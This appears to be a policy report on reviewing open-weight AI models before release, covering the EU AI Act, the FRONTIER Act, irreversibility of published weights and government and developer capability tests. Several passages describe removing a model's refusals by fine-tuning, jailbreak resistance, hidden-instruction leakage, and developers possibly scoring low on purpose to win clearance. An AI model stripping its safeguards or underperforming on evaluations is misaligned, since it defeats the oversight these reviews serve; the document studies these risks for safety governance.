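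The cost of testing is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not Nvidia or Meta. Training a model near the frontier is extremely expensive, and very few small organisations do it. A common fund could pay for testing the models of those that do, such as a start-up with one large investor.

But a developer can't recall published weights, so a mistake is permanent. Taken alone, this would justify reviewing every model, including those that add nothing to what is already available. It matters most when an open model reaches a dangerous ability that people could previously get only through a closed service. POLITICO reported that open models did not yet match the top American ones, and while that remains true, it is reasonable to exempt clearly weaker models. Exempting all open-weight models is not reasonable, because the exemption would still apply after one caught up.

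### What the EU AI Act does differently

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, unless the model is powerful enough to be classed as having "systemic risk". Article 53(2) frees them from most of the Act's documentation duties, provided that the weights, the architecture and information on use are public. Article 54(6) frees providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

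Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules apply to both open and closed models.

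The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93. Under Article 101, it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

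Developers still don't need anyone's approval before they publish. The Act requires them to run the tests, and the Commission can intervene if it has doubts. A review body that required access to every powerful open model before release would go further than the EU does, even though the EU covers more models than the American framework.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model in almost the same words (statutory texts published by CounselStack and the New York State Senate). Both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and neither distinguishes open from closed models. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill with the same threshold (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares what each rule covers.

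| Rule | Training compute | Developers with heavier duties | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ (presumption) | No size test | Commission may evaluate a model |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | None required |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Above 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Yearly audit |
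| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Above 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that spent $2 billion over three years on models it gives away, and earned $40 million from support contracts, would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents, but it would not need an audit, registration or an outside verifier. A closed laboratory that spent the same amount and earned $60 million would need an audit every year.

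The bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for "modification" or "copying". The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model as a service for six months and then published its weights would therefore have to issue a new report. This is one of the few provisions in American bills that treat the same model as posing a different risk once people can download it.

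thezvi recounts an early analysis of the bill which conceded that it wouldn't kill open source but objected that a regulator could move the thresholds. As introduced, however, the bill lets the regulator only raise the compute, revenue and spending lines. The more likely problem is the opposite one. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator could not lower the line to cover it, and Congress would have to change the law.

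According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. That power would be useful against an open-weight model mainly before its developer publishes the weights.

The July version of the bill has not advanced since it went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action in early September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits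 of companies that use AI to build better AI.

The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The rewrite that Trahan outlined on 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California could then set a lower compute line or add duties for published weights, and an open-weight developer might have to follow several sets of rules for a single release. The rewrite's full text isn't public, and the changes described so far don't affect the compute line.

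Trahan will have to introduce the bill again, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The larger majority improves its chances in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House. So the bill still needs Republican support, and losing its Republican co-author would be a setback. A review body being set up this winter can't count on a federal law to define which models it covers.

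### Who could be made to submit a model

Derivative models are the most common hard case. Uren notes that Anysphere built a closed coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anysphere can't say how Moonshot trained the original, and Moonshot has no control over what Anysphere added.

American definitions seem to differ on whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original training. California's law covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, which suggests that a start-up counts only its own training. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model, and it adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning. On a strict reading, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting someone else's frontier model might become a frontier developer. The drafters probably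 didn't intend this, and one more sentence in the definition would fix it.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines have a clearer rule. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The rule protects hobbyists and start-ups, because ordinary adaptation uses a tiny fraction of this. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, so the rule misses the modification that worries reviewers most. The original developer should have to submit the base model for tests that allow for such changes. The maker of a derivative should have to submit it only after a large additional training run, or if it passes a capability threshold that the original didn't.

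Laws often apply to models published abroad even where they are hard to enforce. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based and even if they charge nothing, and the FRONTIER Act covers entities in "foreign commerce". A Chinese laboratory that only posts files on a website has much less to lose by ignoring these rules than one with European or American customers. MacCarthy would enforce a ban through the sites that host models and the cloud companies that run them, since many users depend on one or the other. The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that copies spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users.

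Both are partly right. Pressure on Hugging Face, Amazon and Microsoft would keep most American businesses away from a banned model, and that would matter to a foreign developer that wanted them as customers. It would do little to stop a criminal group from running the model on its own hardware. MacCarthy compares a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, but people still copy films illegally on a huge scale, and they could copy weights the same way.

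A country can't realistically make a foreign developer that does no business there submit anything in advance. The obligation could instead fall on an American company that offers the model as a paid service or builds a large product on it. The body can also test the weights itself once they are public. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were much easier to hijack than American ones. Businesses can use results like these to decide what to avoid, and defenders can use them to decide what to prepare for.

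Combinations of models are harder to assign to anyone. De Mooy warns that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. One open model might plan an attack, another write the code and a third check the results. If each took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but all these laws count each model separately, so none of the three would exceed the American threshold. Counting the total wouldn't help much either, because three copies of a poor model would triple it without making a good model.

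A company that sells the combination as a product could be made to submit it, because the company knows how the parts fit together and the body can find it. Holding the three original developers responsible would make little sense, as they may not know the combination exists. If a private user assembles it at home, nobody will submit it. The body can partly make up for this by testing each base model with a standard set of tools and other models that people can already download. That would show what the new model adds to a combination, although testers can't try every combination.

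Sometimes nobody knows who published the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a surprisingly good model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive later confirmed that someone at a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral came forward, but a thief or a laboratory avoiding the rules would not. Triggers based on compute or revenue don't work when no one reports the figures.

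If an upload is anonymous, only the host could be made to act. A review body could ask large hosts to hold back anonymous uploads above a certain file size, run a short automatic test on them, and report any model that scored near the frontier. Few uploads would be both anonymous and that large, so the cost should be tolerable for a company like Hugging Face, though perhaps not for a site run by volunteers. An uploader could still use a file-sharing network, which has no host. The body would then have to find the files itself and test them after release.

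## How irreversible release changes the reviewer's decision

Openly released weights can't be recalled, so tests run after publication come too late to influence the release. A reviewer can accept a greater chance of error with a closed model because its developer can still fix or withdraw it.

### What a developer can do after release

Suppose a review fails to notice that a new model is very good at breaking into a common type of hospital software. If the model is closed, the developer can spot the attacks in the requests that reach its servers. It can filter out such requests or retrain the model, and every user gets the new version at once. It can also close the attackers' accounts and limit the model to vetted customers. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model.

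Withdrawing a closed model is reversible. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the US government lifted its June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. A developer that withdraws a closed model by mistake loses some revenue and goodwill, so it can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence.

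A developer that has published the weights has none of these controls over the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists much the same controls and concludes that open release removes them permanently. The developer can still publish a corrected version but can't guarantee that users will adopt it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

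Some companies that publish weights say the same. The American company Thinking Machines wrote that "release is irreversible" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), just after publishing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Staff of Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write it.

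### What remains possible with published weights

The developer can ask hosts to remove the files. Stopping downloads slows a model's spread, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), and presumably works best in the first hours, when few people have a copy. Anyone who saved the files can still upload them elsewhere or pass them on by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a model as large as Llama 3.1 fits on a USB stick. Some releases never depended on a host. Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, so no single site could withdraw it.

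The Mixtral example comes from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, NTIA. NTIA also observed that takedown requests are more effective against large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. For the largest models, putting pressure on cloud companies, as MacCarthy proposed, may therefore be a stronger control than removing the files. This pressure becomes less effective as chips improve and people make smaller versions of the model.

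Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, and the developer can sue someone who breaks them, but only after discovering the breach and identifying the user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a derivative model. A licence mainly influences companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

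The developer can also warn people. It can't see how others use its model, but Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed models and the derivatives that appear on public hosts. A warning would help hospitals find and fix the weakness in their software. Attackers would also learn from it what the model is good at, so the developer might first warn the software's maker privately.

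Releasing a safer successor can draw users away from a flawed model, and AISI recommends it as a way to make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner. This should work well for a fault that users dislike, such as a tendency to write insecure code, but it will do little about an ability that attackers want, because they can keep the old version.

Stronger defences work even against copies that nobody can trace. Once hospitals have repaired the software flaw that an attack exploits, the attack fails no matter who runs the model. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. Defences are probably the most useful remedy after an open release, but they take time and money, and the people who pay for them usually had no part in the decision to publish.

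None of these measures recalls existing copies. They change how many people download the model later, how willing people are to use it, or how much damage it can do. A recall would require finding and deleting every copy, including those on computers with no internet connection, or disabling the copies remotely. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that a model runs only with an authorised key, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale. A developer that could withhold the key would also keep much of the control that open release is supposed to give up.

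### The expected loss from a missed flaw

A simple calculation shows how much it matters that open weights cannot be recalled. Let *p* be the probability that a model is released with a serious flaw that the review missed, and let *h* be the harm the flaw does each month. In a closed model, the flaw does harm for *d* months, until the developer notices it and fixes or withdraws the model. In an open model, it does harm for *L* months, until the model is so outdated that hardly anyone uses it. The expected loss is p·h·d for the closed model and p·h·L for the open one.

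In this made-up example, the closed developer needs two weeks to act (d = 0.5 months) and the open model stays useful to attackers for a year and a half (L = 18 months). With the same p and h, the open model's expected loss is 18/0.5 = 36 times as large. A body that accepted a 10% miss rate for closed models would need a miss rate of 10%/36, or about 0.28%, for open models to get the same expected loss.

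Some of the harm would happen without the release. If another developer publishes an equally capable model after four and a half months, attackers could use that one from then on, so three quarters of the 18 months' harm would have occurred anyway. The ratio then falls to 4.5/0.5 = 9, and the acceptable miss rate rises to about 1.1%.

This discount applies only to the open model, because the closed model's two weeks end before the rival appears. If existing tools could already do three quarters of the harm on the first day, both expected losses would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 36. But the smaller absolute loss could be enough to justify a release.

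Four and a half months is a plausible figure for hacking skills. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. An open model that matched the closed frontier might therefore be the only open model at that level for about that long, which gives a ratio between 8 and 14. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

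A review body could hardly prove that it had reached either miss rate. By a common rule of thumb, a body that completes *n* reviews without a miss can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. At six models a year, showing a rate below 10% would take about 30 reviews, or five years. Showing a rate below 1.1% would take about 270 reviews, or 45 years, and showing one below 0.28% would take about 1,080 reviews, or 180 years.

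The body can still lower p by being stricter about which models it clears. The value of p depends on how likely a model is to have a serious flaw and on how often the review misses one. If 2% of the models well below the frontier have such a flaw and the review misses one flaw in eight, p is 0.25%. If half of the most capable models have one, the review must miss no more than about one in 180. Tse and colleagues similarly advise treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The body would estimate these percentages from limited evidence, so it should leave a generous margin.

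According to the same framework, small risks from successive releases add up. With a miss rate of 1.1%, the chance of at least one miss in 30 open releases is about 28%. Flawed open models stay in circulation together because a developer can't withdraw one before the next appears, as it could with a closed model.

### Testing the assumptions

The ratio of 36 is sensitive to how long each kind of model stays exposed. The table changes one assumption at a time.

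| Change to the example | Closed exposure, in months | Open exposure, in months | Ratio | Open miss rate equivalent to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 18 | 36 | 0.28% |
| An equally capable open model appears after 4.5 months | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 1.1% |
| The closed developer takes three months to act | 3 | 18 | 6 | 1.7% |
| There is a 5% chance that thieves take the closed weights at launch | 1.4 | 18 | 13 | 0.76% |
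| The monthly harm falls by 10% each month | 0.5 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.59% |

The comparison between open and closed release changes most when a closed developer is late to withdraw a flawed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes patching and withdrawal as steps open to "risk-conscious developers", and a company that earns most of its revenue from the flawed model might be slower to take them. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) found it hard to tell how often closed models' theoretical safety advantages exist in practice, because companies monitored misuse unevenly and disclosed little about it. If a developer takes three months to act and an equal open model appears after four and a half, the ratio of the second period to the first is only 1.5. A reviewer should ask for evidence of how quickly a closed developer has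 dealt with earlier problems before giving it credit for being able to patch or withdraw a model.

Theft can make a closed model almost open. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but it leaked online in 2023, a case NTIA cites. The table accounts for this risk by calculating the closed exposure as 95% of half a month plus 5% of 18 months. This probably overstates the effect, since a thief may keep the weights private, leaving fewer people able to exploit the flaw. But theft by a hostile government could be more harmful than this calculation reflects.

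In the last row, harm falls over time as defences improve, which roughly halves the ratio. Helping defenders can therefore offset much of the loss of control. The harm per month may also differ between the two kinds of release. It could be higher for an open model because users can remove its safeguards, or lower because few people can afford to run a very large one. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open weights to come mostly from well-resourced groups because of this expense.

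The model also treats harm as building up steadily, which doesn't suit a single catastrophe. Suppose a flaw gives attackers a 50% chance each month of causing one. The chance of a catastrophe is 29% over the closed model's two weeks and close to 100% over the open model's 18 months, so the ratio is only about 3.4. The ratio falls because even a brief closed release would be reckless. For a flaw this dangerous, a reviewer can't rely on withdrawing the closed model, so its review needs a much lower miss rate too.

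Outside users may find faults in an open model sooner than its developer would have, because they can examine the weights directly and try attacks that a closed service would block. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned by studying open weights how easily people can bypass or remove refusals. A discovery shortens the exposure only if the people running the model want the fault fixed. A bank whose model leaks customer data will install a corrected version, but a criminal won't install one that is worse at hacking. Much of the benefit may go to later models, including closed ones, and the formula doesn't count that part.

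The formula also leaves out the other benefits of a release. Suppose an open version would be worth *g* a month more than a closed one for the same 18 months. The extra benefit is 18g, and the extra expected loss is 17.5·p·h. If h is 100 and p is 1%, the extra loss is 17.5, so open release is better if g is above about 1. The long exposure multiplies the expected harm, but the benefits also accumulate over that time. A body that insisted on equal expected losses would therefore refuse some releases that do more good than harm.

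The calculation requires the body to put harms and benefits on one scale, and people will reasonably disagree about how. Bateman and colleagues call such decisions value judgments that reflect tolerance for risk.

Refusing a release also has lasting downsides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. NTIA expected broad restrictions to slow safety research and push investment and talent towards countries with looser rules. Reversing a refusal later can't recover the research missed in the meantime, and a company that has moved abroad may not come back.

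### The value of waiting, and when it runs out

A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Economists use real options theory to value keeping such a choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, summarises the basic result that a positive expected value is generally not enough reason to take an irreversible step now if its payoff is uncertain. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the theory to AI companies, modelling them as waiting, then issuing reversible patches, and occasionally making a change that is harder to undo. Publishing weights is an extreme case of such a change.

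Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Releasing it openly brings benefits of 2 a month for 18 months if it is sound, and a net loss of 300 if it is flawed. Immediate release has an expected value of 0.9 × 36 − 0.1 × 300 = 2.4, so it seems just worthwhile. Now suppose each month of further testing and monitored use has a 75% chance of revealing any remaining flaw, and the body refuses open release if it finds one.

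| Months of delay | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 30.6 | 7.5 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 1.9 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 0.5 | 26.5 |

The first month of delay adds more than 20 to the value, and the second adds less than 4. The third lowers it slightly, because little is left to discover. A limit of 30 days, as in Hassabis's plan, would capture most of the gain in this example. But testing may be much less informative. If each month revealed only one in ten of the remaining flaws, the best delay would be five months, and it would raise the value only to 5.7. The body should therefore ask what it expects to learn from a delay before requesting one. If nobody is running new tests or watching how people use the model, each month of delay only reduces the expected benefits by 1.8.

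The option to wait and learn also loses value as a deadline approaches, according to *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (2018), which models investment in natural resource reserves. For open weights, the deadline may be another developer's open release of an equally capable model, after which holding this one back prevents little misuse. The gap of four to seven months that AISI measured is down from six to ten months for most of 2025, so the useful delay may be getting shorter.

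AISI calls this gap preparation time for defenders. Defenders can use it only if someone gives them access to a capable model or at least tells them what is coming. Thinking Machines proposes giving access in stages for this purpose, but says the stages must move quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. It also argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in a similar way. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

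In 2024, public debate treated the value of waiting mainly as a reason to delay restrictions. NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option to restrict some models later. It argued that a ban would have cut off much of the evidence needed to decide. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) took a middle position and asked for small delays and tests in proportion to a model's risk.

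NTIA's approach left the government free to act later, but each release in the meantime was permanent. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a risk might appear only after a dangerous model was out. Climate policy raises a similar problem, because governments learn about the damage while emissions accumulate. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that waiting to cut emissions can be best if learning is fast and the damage slow, while early action is better if learning is slow and the damage fast. By that reasoning, NTIA's advice was sensible for the open models of 2024, which had caused little known catastrophic harm, but it is harder to defend for a model that could help someone cause serious damage within weeks.

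The NTIA report suggested testing the most capable closed models to learn what open models could do later, and this suggestion has become more useful since. A review body could run such tests continuously and start warning defenders months before an open-weight developer submits a comparable model. Some of the learning would then be done before the review began, so the developer would face a shorter delay.

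A body also needs the power to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that waiting counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later. Under voluntary review, a developer can remove that choice by publishing its weights while testers are still working. A contract could give the body a limited right if each developer promised, when submitting a model, not to publish the weights before an agreed date. The contract should let the body extend that date once if it finds a specific problem, because a fixed date would give the developer a reason to answer questions slowly.

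## Testing a model whose safeguards others can remove

A reviewer has a few weeks before publication to find out what a model can do without its safeguards. Users can remove the model's refusals, so testing the refusals mostly shows how the model behaves for people who don't alter it.

A sensible review starts by recording the exact weights and testing the model as supplied. Testers then alter a copy to bring out its most dangerous abilities, compare it with open models that people can already download, and estimate what later tools and training could add. Outsiders check the work, and the body writes its finding. The fullest published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, done before the company published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests and results.

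### The exact weights and the model as supplied

The reviewer copies the files and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. After publication, anyone can hash the downloaded files and check that the reviewer tested the same ones. If the developer also plans to publish compressed versions, the reviewer needs a hash of each, because compression changes the weights.

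Small differences between versions can make results hard to compare. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mostly covers the released one. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a leading OpenAI closed model at the time, in the paper, but o3 scored higher in the model card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives gpt-oss's deficit as 1.2 points. Gaps this small are probably noise, but if a release depended on one, the review body would have to know which version produced each score.

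Developers may also want to change a model during the review. Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. If a developer submitted improved weights in the third week, some tests would have to start again. The body should decide in advance which ones, to avoid arguing about it with every developer.

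Testers then run the unaltered model with the developer's recommended settings. This shows what ordinary users will get and gives a baseline for measuring the effect of later changes. gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. That score showed that the refusals worked, but it didn't measure how much biology the model knew.

Some weaknesses that appear at this stage matter more to businesses than to attackers. gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, about as well as OpenAI's closed o4-mini. But it was worse at keeping a company's hidden instructions from users, scoring 83% to o4-mini's 99%, a gap that would matter to a bank planning to build a customer service on the model.

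### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then used its own best training methods on copies of gpt-oss. It removed the model's refusals almost completely while keeping its scores on general science questions. It also trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. It did not do the same for the ability to improve AI systems, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area and thought extra training would hardly change this.

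The study tested whether either copy would come close to the danger level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table combines the biology results from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower |
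| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher in the paper, lower in the model card |
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |

The altered model had a lot of knowledge but was poor at fixing mistakes in laboratory work, even after training aimed at that weakness. Some of its improvement came from answering questions it had previously refused, and some from better use of a web browser. Asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. The biosecurity group SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model that also had a browser.

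The expert scores are uncertain because the paper and the model card describe the 54% differently. The paper describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%. The altered model scored below both figures, so the discrepancy didn't affect the result, but whether a model scoring 48% had outperformed the experts would depend on which figure was used.

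For hacking, OpenAI trained the second copy on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The copy's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed about three points below o3's. Without hints, it failed to complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. gpt-oss had not refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

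More attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many tries, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice them.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, and OpenAI published the weights. The study is much better evidence than a set of refusal tests, but "worst case" overstates what it shows. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data, simple tools, and no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A more skilful team might have got more out of the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case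 behaviour rigorously. A reviewer should therefore present such a result as the most that one team could get from the model with a stated budget.

Few other developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight release with reported tests of this kind. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing a necessary step before open release. When they describe the release of GLM-5.3, they mention safety evaluations but don't say whether anyone tested an altered copy.

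### Comparing a new model with the best open one

A high score is less worrying if people can already download a model that scores as high. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study. With these included, at least one open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that its release was unlikely to advance open models' biological capabilities significantly. The conclusion depended partly on timing, since gpt-oss might have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier.

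OpenAI didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do, which errs on the side of caution. A review body could correct this by giving the strongest existing open model the same extra training once and reusing the results in later reviews.

The number of tasks also limits what a comparison can show. Suppose a new model solves 42% of 100 hacking tasks and the best available open model solves 38%. If each model gets its own random sample of *n* tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is

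1.96 × √[(0.42 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.62) / *n*]

With 100 tasks per model, the margin of error is about 14 points. The new model could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 18 points better, so the test cannot show which model is better. About 1,150 tasks per model would reduce the margin to 4 points. Even then, if the true difference were 4 points, the measured difference would exceed the margin only about half the time. To detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, the body would need roughly 2,350 tasks per model.

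Testing both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed a good deal, because the same tasks are usually hard for both. Suppose that, of all the tasks, the new model solves 10% that the old one fails and fails 6% that the old one solves. Their results then differ on only 16% of the tasks. The margin of error is about 8 points with 100 shared tasks and 4 points with about 380.

Even 380 tasks may be too many when experts have to write each one. OpenAI's new troubleshooting test was based on 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories, and 12 experts took the test to provide a human score. A review body could combine several such tests or accept a wide margin of error. If it does the latter, it should report the upper end of the range (18 points in the first example), because readers could easily take "no significant difference" to mean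 that the two models are equally dangerous.

Comparing each model only with the latest open one can also hide a gradual rise in scores. If each of five releases scores 4 points more than the best open model before it, the best open score rises by 20 points, though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

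### Government tests of open-weight models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the public had an independent test of a leading open-weight model a few days before the planned release.

One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, reached step 11 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

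The institutes also tested K3 on 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the leading models managed on about 20 tasks. If each task is treated as pass or fail, the sample-size formula gives a margin of about 19 points for the 8-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.2, so these tasks alone are weak evidence that K3 is better. The ranking is probably right, because both models faced the same tasks and K3 also did better on the network test. The institutes called the results preliminary and gave K3's overall score a wider margin than the other models'.

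K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed little. But the assessment doesn't describe any further training for hacking, so it is closer to a test of the model as supplied than to a test of the worst case.

The US centre, CAISI, had already tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so V4 Pro's odds were about a third of Opus 4.6's. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas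 AISI's estimate of four to seven months covered only hacking.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which is good practice for a review body too. But while a developer advertising a model wants high scores, one hoping for clearance may want low ones. Secret tests alone don't protect against deliberately low scores, so testers also have to check that they are getting the best out of the model. CAISI did a simple version of this check by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

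CAISI tested V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and does not describe testing an altered version. It had earlier found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These tests help track the progress of open models, but a body deciding on a release would also have to test the worst case.

### What later tools and training could add

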